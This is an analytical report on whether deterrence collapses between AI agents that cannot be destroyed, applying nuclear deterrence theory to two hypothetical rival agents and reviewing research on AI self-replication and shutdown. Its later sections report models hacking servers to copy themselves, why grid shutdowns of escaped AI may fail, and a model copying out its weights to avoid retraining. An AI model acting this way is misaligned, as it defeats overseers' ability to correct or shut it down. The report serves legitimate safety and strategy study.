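# Whether deterrence between AI systems collapses when neither side can be destroyed

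## What does deterrence mean when neither AI system can be destroyed?

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. Courts, trading partners and armies all rely on it, but the theory developed around nuclear weapons. Most of the innovative work dates from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s, according to the overview *Deterrence theory*. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes the usual explanation of how deterrence kept the United States and the Soviet Union from total war. Each side could expect that if it attacked, the other's surviving forces would destroy it in retaliation, which is known as a second strike.

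AI systems fit this picture badly because they are software, which is easy to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls easy duplication a fundamental fact about such systems. An AI system with enough copies in enough places might survive anything a rival does to it. If two rivals are both in that position, neither can threaten to destroy the other, and it becomes unclear what they could threaten instead.

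### Two rivals with many copies

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own towards a goal, for instance by signing contracts or running code. Alder buys electricity and freight capacity for a shipping group, which is its principal, the organisation it acts for. Forty copies of Alder run in data centres in the Netherlands, Canada and Singapore. The owners of those data centres are its hosts, which supply the hardware and accounts it uses. Birch does the same work for a competing group, from data centres in Brazil, Finland and Japan.

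Alder and Birch bid for the same contracts. Alder could win more of them by breaking into Birch's accounts and wiping its Finnish servers. That would damage Birch but not destroy it, because the copies in Brazil and Japan would keep running and could rebuild the Finnish ones within days. Birch could do the same to Alder, with the same result.

This can happen even if Alder and Birch are both doing exactly what their principals want. Hammond and his co-authors define conflict as a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, and point out that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

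In this report, an AI system is indestructible if its opponent cannot remove every working copy. Such a system may still lose hardware, money, speed or influence. We assume that Alder and Birch meet this definition. Whether any existing system does depends on the evidence about self-replication.

### Punishment and denial

Glenn Snyder, the American political scientist who supplied much of the vocabulary of deterrence, defined it most broadly as the power to dissuade, which he saw as the negative side of political power. *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition as its epigraph. One party threatens a sanction if the other acts, or promises a reward if it does not, and neither the threat nor the promise has to involve military force. By this definition, Birch could deter Alder by threatening a lawsuit or by offering to pay it to stay away.

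In a 1959 monograph, Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment is the threat to impose a loss after an attack. Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed or making it require too many resources to attempt. Birch uses punishment if it threatens to answer a raid by emptying Alder's accounts, and denial if it guards its own accounts so well that a raid would probably fail.

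*Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) distinguishes both kinds of deterrence from defence. Deterrence acts on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. The same firewall can deter Alder, if Alder learns of it and does not attack, or defend against Alder, if Alder attacks anyway and fails.

Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* presents Snyder's comparison of punishment and denial from the 1959 monograph. Punishment threatens high damage but is generally less credible, because a defender may hesitate to start a hugely destructive exchange. Denial threatens less damage, but the damage is much more probable and easier for an attacker to estimate. Snyder added that no absolutely sharp line separates the two. For example, a raid that fails and exposes Alder's best intrusion tools both denies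 Alder its prize and punishes it.

### The basic condition

A threat of retaliation deters an attack if the attack's expected gain is smaller than the probability of retaliation times the loss that retaliation imposes. In symbols:

*qB − k < pL*

Here *B* is what the attacker gains from a successful attack, *q* the chance of success, *k* what the attacker loses by mounting the attack, *p* the chance that the victim retaliates, and *L* what the attacker loses if it does. All five are the attacker's estimates, so Alder attacks if it does not know that Birch is able and willing to hit back.

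Suppose Alder can raid Birch for $1 million, with a 60% chance of gaining contracts worth $10 million. Alder's expected gain is $5 million after the cost of the raid. The other factors vary in the table.

| Case | Expected gain | Chance of retaliation | Loss from retaliation | Expected loss | Does Alder attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch can freeze accounts and wipe servers | $5m | 50% | $12m | $6m | No |
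| Birch can destroy Alder outright | $5m | 2% | $300m | $6m | No |
| Alder spreads its money and hardware more widely | $5m | 50% | $8m | $4m | Yes |
| As above, but Birch's better defences cut the chance of success to 40% | $3m | 50% | $8m | $4m | No |

In the second case, Birch can deter Alder with an improbable threat because a 2% chance of losing everything is enough to dissuade Alder. If Birch cannot destroy Alder, the loss *L* has a ceiling, so the probability of retaliation *p* has to be higher. With a maximum loss of $12 million, Alder must believe retaliation is more than about 42% likely. If the maximum is below $5 million, even certain retaliation will not deter Alder. Indestructibility alone therefore does not determine whether deterrence works. Punishment fails between indestructible rivals when the prize is worth more than the worst loss the victim can impose, though denial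 can still reduce the value of the prize.

Other versions of the condition exist, and the differences matter more here than they did in the Cold War. Yamashita reports one by the political scientist Alexander George, *p(C + R) > (1 − p)B*, where *C* is the attacker's cost and *R* the damage it expects to suffer. George's formula counts the benefit only if no retaliation comes, which assumes that retaliation always cancels the gain. That is a fair assumption if retaliation means nuclear war, but Alder might be punished and still keep the contracts. If retaliation is 80% likely and the cost and prize are the same as before, the penalty needed to deter the raid is just over $1.5 million under George's formula and more than $6.25 million under the condition above.

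### Existence, capacity and possessions

An attack can deprive an AI system of its existence, its capacity to act, or its possessions. The system exists as long as at least one working copy survives. Its capacity to act consists of whatever the copies need to operate, including computing power, network connections, access to accounts, and hosts willing to keep serving them. Its possessions are what the system or its principal owns and values but the system does not need to operate, such as savings, contracts or trade secrets. A system that cannot be destroyed can still lose its capacity to act and its possessions.

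An AI system can lose nearly all its capacity to act and still exist. If Alder's attacks reduced Birch to one copy on one server, with no network link and no money, Birch could neither bid for a contract nor retaliate. The loss of capacity may also be temporary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how a state could show that it will not strike first, describes a mechanism that would lock or degrade key assets for a set period if that state did strike. The paper lists AI systems among these assets, along with weapons and financial infrastructure. A locked AI system would still exist but would lose its capacity to act until the period ended.

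Cold War planners knew that a retaliatory force needs more than survival to deter an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) listed survival as one of six hurdles that such a force has to clear. It must run stably and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the enemy's active defences, and destroy the target despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* likewise says that the system of control has to survive the attack it is supposed to deter.

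### What nuclear strategy wanted to survive

Strategists valued forces that could survive a first strike because a threat to retaliate is worthless if the attacker can destroy the forces behind it by striking first. Wohlstetter considered a journalist's suggestion that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He estimated that even if the bombers were at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving the attack would be around one in a million.

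The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a balance of deterrence is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Two gunfighters in the Old West could each kill the other, and that made them more likely to shoot, because whoever drew first would live. If both were sure of living long enough to return fire, neither would gain by drawing first.

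As a defender's arsenal grows, the number of missiles needed to disarm it grows faster. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. The attacker must then fire a little over 200 missiles against an arsenal of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800, because it has to aim several at each target in the larger arsenals. An AI system with many copies has the same advantage, and it needs only one surviving copy to continue existing, though it may need many more to retaliate.

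In Schelling's scheme, stability required protecting weapons and leaving people exposed. Concealment, dispersal and hard shelters could protect a missile force, but Chicago, he remarked, cannot be hidden. He compared the result to the old custom of exchanging hostages, because each side had the other's population within reach of its weapons. Strategists call cities countervalue targets, which an enemy attacks because their owner values them, and missile bases counterforce targets, which an enemy attacks because they give their owner the power to fight.

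If Alder attacks Birch, Birch itself survives along with its means of retaliation. Wohlstetter's retaliating force had to overcome the enemy's protections at its last hurdle, and one of these was dispersal. An AI system spread over several countries is already dispersed. If nuclear retaliation was terrible because it threatened the other side's existence, that threat is gone. But each system's possessions and capacity are still exposed, which leaves an older danger, the incentive to strike first. If Alder could cut off all of Birch's copies for a week, Birch could not retaliate that week, and Alder would have the same reason to strike first that a gunfighter has to draw first.

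A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes it possible to see how these changes pull against each other. In its nuclear case, a first strike becomes worthwhile once the prize exceeds

*V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the destruction suffered if it does not, and *I* a cost paid either way. Set *I* at 1 and *D* at 100. A strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy pays for any prize above about 12; at a 10% chance, the prize has to exceed 910. Now let retaliation do a tenth of the damage, so that *D* is 10. At a 10% chance of success the threshold falls to 100. But a blow that must eliminate an indestructible rival has almost no chance of success, and at 1% the threshold is back up to 1,090. So indestructibility makes retaliation less frightening and the knockout blow less attractive. It leaves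 open the raid that aims at something smaller.

The paper applies its model to a race to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). It concludes that deterrence fails there because the winner would dominate the loser completely, leaving it unable to launch a second strike. Alder and Birch are in a different situation because both can always recover.

### The claim and three alternatives to it

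The claim that deterrence requires a threat to existence has a Cold War precedent. National Institute for Public Policy (2022) describes and rejects the doctrine that deterrence is stable only if both societies are vulnerable to nuclear attack. Supporters of that doctrine opposed missile defences for cities. When the Reagan administration proposed a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, the philosopher Henry Shue remarked drily that it would lift everyone into a realm "made safe for conventional war".

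Deterrence may still work when neither AI system can be destroyed, because an attacker can lose things other than its existence. Some current proposals already rely on smaller threats. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a scheme in which states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the AI projects concerned. The punished state would lose a project but survive. This shows that strategists take such threats seriously, but not that the threats would work between the AI systems themselves.

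If deterrence by threat of destruction is gone, three descriptions of what follows are on offer.

Chronic conflict is fighting that recurs without a final settlement or victory. For example, Alder raids Birch, Birch rebuilds and raids back, and the cycle resumes after every truce, while both agents steadily devote resources to attack and repair.

In a limited conflict, both sides refrain from using some of the means of harm they have. The evidence is a gap between what each agent could do and what it does. For example, Alder steals Birch's bids but never touches the power supply of Birch's data centres, though it has access. Without proof of that access, restraint looks the same as weakness. In *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, Rothenberg (1967) judged that the nuclear balance probably deterred major provocations but left minor ones unaffected or even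 encouraged them. He also thought that small wars stayed risky because nobody could be sure where escalation would stop. Alder and Birch can't escalate to a war of extinction, so the risk of escalation deters small attacks less between them.

The last possibility is pointless conflict, which neither side has reason to start because no outcome would improve its position. Its precedent is the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that mutual vulnerability produces a stalemate and makes further competition irrational. Caitlin Talmadge summarises the theory in her introduction to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*. In the book under review, Brendan Rittenhouse Green challenges the theory by asking why the superpowers kept competing anyway.

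These outcomes overlap, since a conflict can be both chronic (long-lasting) and limited (fought at low intensity). Not all of them amount to a collapse of deterrence. If Alder spares the power supply because it fears Birch's retaliation, deterrence is still working at that level. Deterrence would collapse fully only if Birch's ability to retaliate did not affect how often or how hard Alder attacked.

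Peace is the hardest observation to interpret, because it can mean either that deterrence is working or that neither side would gain from attacking. An observer can tell these apart when retaliation becomes temporarily impossible, for instance during a long failure of Birch's networks that leaves its accounts no easier to rob. If Alder attacks then, the threat of retaliation had been deterring it, but if it still does nothing, it probably had nothing to gain.

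## How close are AI systems to being impossible to destroy?

Alder and Birch are indestructible by assumption. For real systems, the closest evidence comes from tests of self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of a model on another machine without human help. A system that can do this faster than an opponent can remove the copies will outlast the opponent's attacks. When UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, examined seven earlier models, they were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

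### Replication between servers

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Palisade told AI agents to break into a server and install a model there, along with the software and instructions it needs to act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4 over a similar period. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

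A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Claude has no access to its own weights, so in these runs, instead of copying itself, it installed Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. When Qwen models copied themselves, the most successful version did so in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it spread from a server in Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention.

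The targets were easy to attack, however, because the researchers had planted a flaw in each one, left out the defences a company would normally have, and told the agents where to look. Every target also had the graphics processors (GPUs) that large models run on. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with GPUs. O'Reilly, a critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, knew of nobody who had done this outside a laboratory with a model running on the captured machines.

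*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, built around a model small enough to run on one GPU. The Toronto-led group released it 15 times in a more varied network, a sealed set of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. After seven days it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. Infected machines without a GPU could not run the model, so they sent their queries to infected machines that had one. An opponent that removed the worm from only the GPU machines would have left the remaining copies unable to plan.

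### Replication on household devices

The largest models have to run in data centres, which makes them easier to monitor and shut down (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, or weights. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked at much smaller models. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

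They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 300-word email would take about 17 minutes.

A separate test of spread from one machine to the next used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model with public weights, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30B parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that such a replicator might be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days.

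Even slow doubling can make a system hard to remove. If the number of copies doubles every three days, a thousand become a million in a month. An opponent would have to remove more than half of all copies every three days just to shrink the total.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He did not consider running a small model on cheap televisions a security crisis. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the targets without passwords. Anthropic's researchers concede part of this, calling their result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices required no login, according to the Dispute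 Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

A limitation that matters more for deterrence is that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because it was too big for the devices it was spreading to. 林 (2026) points out in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？* that it installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on those devices. An opponent could have stopped the spread by unplugging GLM-5.2's server. Anthropic's tests therefore did not show a working replicator on household devices, though the TV boxes suggest that a lack of expensive hardware would not by itself prevent one.

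### Switching a system off from outside

An opponent that cannot delete every copy of an AI system might try to cut off its electricity. In the Brown University paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that American authorities could not do this quickly within the law. They arrange the possible responses to an escaped AI system in six steps, ending with the costliest and least precise.

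| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the firm using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware outside the developer's control |
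| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force others to cut its network connections | Network companies, data centre operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

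Backup power is already a practical obstacle to shutting down an AI system by cutting its electricity. The paper describes two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. Finding the right building may also be hard. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many smaller, less visible sites could host one. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that moves faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

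Most of the early rungs of the ladder rely on people who would normally want to stop the system, such as its developer and hosts. But Alder's principal and hosts want it to keep running, so a rival AI system like Birch would have to trick them, bribe them or break in. If Birch were willing to break the law, it would not face the legal delays that a government does, but it could not order a utility to do anything. Alder's survival may therefore depend more on its owner than on its ability to replicate. A shipping group that keeps backups and pays its hosting bills can restore Alder without Alder having to break into anything.

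More drastic methods exist in theory. Vermeer, at the research organisation RAND, explores three ways to counter a rogue AI system spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools built for the purpose. Birch needs electronics and the internet as much as Alder does, so the first two would probably hurt it just as badly.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. This distinction may not matter much for deterrence. If Birch would lose more by destroying Alder than the whole rivalry is worth, Alder has little reason to believe Birch's threat to do it.

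### What limits survival

A large model takes much less hardware to store than to run. At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it would take nearly 2,900 TV boxes if the number needed grew in proportion to the model's size, and it would be far slower than the 26B model. The stored file becomes a working copy only when somebody loads it onto suitable hardware, and an opponent can watch for large purchases of that hardware or attack the data centres that have it.

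Flaws that all the copies share are a second limit. Suppose Birch attacks all 40 of Alder's copies, and each has a 5% chance of surviving independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

*1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%*

With 400 copies, Alder's chance of survival is almost 100%. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that Birch knows of a flaw that lets it disable every copy at once. That lowers Alder's chance of survival to about 61% with 40 copies, and the chance cannot rise above 70% however many copies Alder adds.

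WannaCry, an older worm that disrupted Britain's health service in 2017, could enter computers only through a fixed set of flaws. Guan and colleagues observe that fixing those flaws was enough to interrupt the spread of such worms. Their own worm could look for other ways in, and it exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. That makes its spread harder to block, but copies with the same weights will tend to make the same mistakes, so a message that deceives one of them will probably deceive the others.

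Alder could reduce this risk by running on several different models. If Birch then disabled one of them, an agent with Alder's accounts and instructions would keep running on another. It isn't obvious that this agent would still be Alder.

### Does a weaker or altered copy count?

Air and colleagues treat self-replication as copying a model's weights, its instructions, and the software through which it acts. By that standard, Claude did not replicate itself when it installed Qwen, though it left behind an agent that could continue the task. They also mention that a capable system might get around its hardware needs by substituting another model or by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Either would make survival easier because a different model would survive in place of the original.

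Whether Alder should count such a successor as its own survival depends on what Alder values. If it cares only about winning contracts for the shipping group, a successor is worth whatever contracts it can win, and surviving as a system that can hardly do anything makes little difference to deterrence. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of losing $300 million was enough to deter Alder from a raid with an expected gain of $5 million. Suppose Birch can no longer destroy Alder but can reduce it to a small copy worth a tenth as much. Alder then risks losing $270 million, and a 2% chance of that is an expected loss of $5.4 million, which still outweighs the gain. The threat would fail only if the small copy were worth more than a sixth of the original.

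But if Alder cares about preserving its exact weights, a copy on a hard drive in a vault would be enough, and Birch would have almost nothing to threaten Alder with.

Alder would still exist in a sense if only an altered copy survived, but that could be worse for Alder than deletion. Air and colleagues note that further training can remove the safety training of a model with public weights. If Birch stole Alder's weights, it could use the same method to make a copy that worked for Birch.

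There is some evidence that a model can act to avoid being altered. The Palisade paper cites an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This was one model in a contrived situation, and the UK institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. It may be too early to say that current systems have a settled view of what counts as their own survival.

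In analyzing deterrence, it seems most sensible to count an agent as surviving if a working copy still pursues its goal, and to treat any loss of ability as a loss of capacity. Under this definition, an agent survives even if its only copy runs slowly on TV boxes and can do very little, but not if that copy has been captured and retrained.

### Cheap existence, expensive operation

Models with public weights are already close to permanent. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from a public website instead of copying them from the machine it was on. An opponent who wiped every server in the experiment would have left the website's copy intact. The smaller Qwen models run on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent built on one of them could restart almost anywhere if somebody had kept its instructions and records.

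An AI system that runs on one of the largest models is still vulnerable. It depends on data centres that an opponent can find, and the developers of most such models keep the weights private. If the system fell back on a small model after an attack, it might lose much of its ability to act.

Nobody has shown a pair of AI systems like Alder and Birch, each able to recover from anything the other does. Palisade's targets had no defences and Anthropic's had no logins, so those tests measured how well a system spreads when nothing resists it, not how long it would last against an opponent that kept removing its copies. Neither test pitted two replicating systems against each other.

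## Did deterrence ever depend on destroying the opponent?

The theory behind deterrence rests on hurting an opponent that survives to respond, although the nuclear standoff made destruction look essential. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the opponent wants. Hurting an opponent gains nothing directly, so it is useful only if the opponent changes its behaviour to avoid further harm.

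### Force and the power to hurt

If Alder breaks into Birch's accounts and takes the money, it is using brute force, and its success depends on whether its tools can beat Birch's defences. If Alder threatens to publish Birch's trade secrets unless Birch withdraws from an auction, it is relying on the power to hurt. Whether the threat works depends on how much Birch minds losing its secrets and whether it believes Alder will keep quiet if it withdraws.

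Schelling observed that opposing strengths may cancel each other out, while one side's pain does little or nothing to reduce the other's. Two countries can therefore hurt each other even when neither can overpower the other. Greeks and Turks on Cyprus, for example, could hurt each other indefinitely, although neither could quite seize what it wanted. Two indestructible AI systems might likewise be able to harm each other even if neither could win.

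Even between nuclear powers, carrying out the threat would have achieved very little. Schelling remarked that killing a hundred million Soviet people would be useless in stopping a Soviet attack, especially if the United States meant to do it afterwards anyway. The expectation of those deaths, however, might prevent the attack.

The expectation of harm can influence an opponent only if the side making the threat knows what the opponent values. The opponent also has to know which action will bring the harm, and believe that refraining from it will prevent the harm. Schelling wrote that certain death "gives him no choice". The two sides' interests also cannot be completely opposed, since an enemy that enjoys inflicting pain for its own sake has no reason to stop when its victim gives in.

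The basic condition for deterrence, *qB − k < pL*, leaves out this need for reassurance. It assumes that Birch will leave Alder alone if Alder does not attack. If there is a chance *r* that Birch imposes the loss anyway, the condition becomes

*qB − k < (p − r)L*

In the earlier example, Alder expected to gain $5 million from a raid, and a 50% chance of losing $12 million was enough to stop it. Now suppose Alder thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch will strike even if Alder doesn't raid. Raiding then adds only 40 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of $4.8 million, which is less than the gain, so Alder goes ahead. If Birch is certain to strike whatever Alder does, raiding adds no risk and the right-hand side is zero, however large the loss.

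### Why total destruction ends the bargaining

A kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to trade. Schelling saw the same logic in Genghis Khan, who at first exterminated the peoples he defeated because he thought they could never be safe neighbours. Later he forced captives to march in front of his army, so that their relatives could not resist without killing them first. In 1847, American forces took Mexico City with little destruction, and because the Mexicans wanted it back, the Americans could exchange it for everything they wanted from the war.

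The atomic bombs of 1945 destroyed two cities, but in Schelling's account their political target was the survivors in Tokyo, who could still lose the rest of the country. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, proposed in 1962 that a nuclear war should begin with attacks on military forces and spare the enemy's cities. The threat to destroy those cities could then restrain the enemy during the war, but only while the cities still stood.

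Carrying out part of a threat therefore weakens it. Suppose Birch can reach $12 million of Alder's assets and destroys $8 million of them when it first retaliates. Birch can then threaten only the remaining $4 million, which is too little to deter Alder from a raid with an expected gain of $5 million.

Schelling also imagined a nuclear war in which countries could drop only one bomb per day. He thought it would resemble guerrilla warfare on an enormous scale, with time to reconsider between attacks. A conflict between Alder and Birch could well be like this. Birch cannot destroy Alder, so it always has an opponent to bargain with, and it can threaten Alder's servers again whenever Alder rebuilds them. But Alder can tolerate losing an asset that it can rebuild within days. Two systems that cannot destroy each other can therefore still hurt each other, though perhaps much less than nuclear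 powers could.

### How much damage was enough?

In the 1960s, the American government quantified the losses it thought would deter the Soviet Union. Under a criterion called assured destruction, American forces had to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* takes these figures from a book by two former Pentagon officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith.

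Their office calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industry. Another 100 would raise these shares to only 21% and 72%, and further warheads would add even less, because the most populous and productive cities were the first targets. The criterion partly reflects these diminishing returns.

The amount of destruction considered necessary for deterrence partly reflects a need to limit spending. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, McNamara kept asking the strategist William Kaufmann what the ceiling on nuclear forces should be, and he and his staff made some arbitrary assumptions to find one. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* says the amount needed cannot be determined precisely. It suggests 55 million deaths, about 23%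 of the projected population, and the destruction of more than two-thirds of industrial capacity.

Officials often described this damage as if it would destroy the Soviet Union. The same Pentagon memorandum equates it with destroying the country as a national society. In a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara defined assured destruction as the ability to destroy Soviet and Chinese society. In his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, he said the damage must be enough to leave the aggressor's society no longer viable.

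The figures describe less than the total destruction that the language suggests. If 55 million of the projected 240 million people died, about 185 million would survive, at least at first. The criterion was based on losses of people and factories, and it did not require the United States to eliminate the Soviet government or all of its weapons. American planners evidently believed that a loss well short of extermination would deter. This offers limited support for deterrence between indestructible rivals, because losing nearly a quarter of a country's people is far worse than losing a few data centres.

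Nobody knows whether the figures were right. Keith Payne (2012), an American nuclear strategist, criticises the methodology for making it seem that mathematics could answer how much is enough. The Soviet Union never launched the attack, but that does not show the threshold was right. The loss needed to deter an attacker also depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. If Birch is about to win every contract in the market, Alder may attack Birch despite the threat of a punishment that would normally deter it.

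Threats of total destruction also failed to deter some offences. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A threat to use them would not have been credible, because the stakes for Americans were not high enough to risk a Russian nuclear strike in return. Deterring smaller offences required smaller punishments, even when both sides could destroy each other. Most of what Alder might do to Birch, such as stealing a bid or freezing an account, is a smaller offence of this kind.

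### Opponents who could not be found

Soviet cities had known locations, but armies have also tried to coerce people they could not catch, usually by attacking whatever those people had to leave behind. During the American war against the Cheyenne in 1868, General Sheridan had trouble pursuing bands that could move freely while there was grass for their ponies, so he attacked their camps in winter, when they could not move their animals and villages. Schelling described these operations as punitive attacks on people rather than military engagements.

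Britain used aircraft in the same way against Arabian tribesmen in the 1920s and 1930s. Lord Portal, a British air marshal who took part in the bombing, insisted that the British must give a tribe an alternative to being bombed and tell it as clearly as possible what that alternative was. This is the same as Schelling's requirement of reassurance.

Terrorist groups are a harder case because they may have no villages to threaten, and some of their members want to die. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in *Deterring Terrorism* (*International Security*, winter 2005/06) that states can still deter some terrorist groups. A person willing to die for a cause still wants it to succeed. If an attack would make the group's political aim harder to achieve, the group has a reason not to carry it out, even if the state cannot find or eliminate the people involved.

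Their main example is the southern Philippines, where the Moro Islamic Liberation Front was fighting for Muslim self-rule, a local goal on which a government could conceivably compromise. Helping international terrorists might have brought the United States more fully into the war on the government's side and put that goal out of reach, so the Front had something to lose besides its members' lives.

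The argument requires the state to leave a group alone, or at least treat it better, if the group refrains from attacking. Hunting every member regardless raises *r* in the condition above and weakens deterrence, as Trager and Zagorcheva recognised. Such restraint is politically difficult for a government whose citizens the group has already killed. It may also be pointless if the group wants something the state would never grant, because an attack then leaves the group's cause no worse off.

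Threats of retaliation can also fail to deter. Some groups attack in order to provoke retaliation, hoping it will bring them recruits, and leaders who want to hold back may be unable to control a splinter faction. The Philippine case, like most evidence about deterrence, is hard to interpret, because the Front might have kept its distance from international terrorists for reasons unrelated to the threat.

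I think this is still the closest human precedent for threatening an AI system that can't be destroyed, because it separates what an opponent wants from the opponent's survival.

### Would a rogue AI have anything to fear?

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI system outside human control. They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable, self-preserving AI system is unlikely to have such incentives or make decisions this way. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may stop working. They recommend monitoring for such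 systems and preparing teams to respond to one, though they acknowledge that one may be unlikely to emerge in the near term.

Hendrycks (2025) gives a second reason for doubt in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post announcing *Superintelligence Strategy*, his paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. He writes that powerful nations can deter each other in various ways, but "nonstate actors cannot be subject ...". He is discussing a proposal to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. The remark is about human groups, and applying it to AI systems takes a further argument. It is also compatible with deterrence that works on some groups some of the time, which is all that Trager and Zagorcheva need.

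The argument that a rogue AI system cannot be deterred combines the claims that it has nothing to lose, that nobody can locate it, and that it does not weigh consequences. Alder could be indestructible even if all three claims were false.

An indestructible system would have nothing to lose only if it cared about nothing except continuing to exist. Alder also wants contracts, and it needs money and hardware to win them. The Los Alamos paper assumes more than survival when it describes an AI system that has secured its own computing power or energy. An opponent that could not interrupt those supplies either would have much less to threaten. But having forty copies in rented data centres does not show that a system's capacity to act is secure.

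Being hard to locate is more closely related to being indestructible, because scattering copies in unknown places is one way to make them hard to remove. But Birch might know the address of every data centre that runs Alder and still be unable to shut them all down. Birch also does not need to find every copy to retaliate. It only needs to find something Alder values, such as the shipping group's offices, ships or bank accounts.

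Identifying the attacker is a separate problem. Generous and colleagues note that deterrence works only if an aggressor expects to get caught, and that AI could make cyberattacks harder to trace. Suppose Birch retaliates half the time when it knows who robbed it, but can identify Alder in only 60% of raids. The chance of retaliation falls to 30%, and Alder's expected loss falls from $6 million to $3.6 million, which is too little to deter the raid. The result would be the same if Alder had only one copy.

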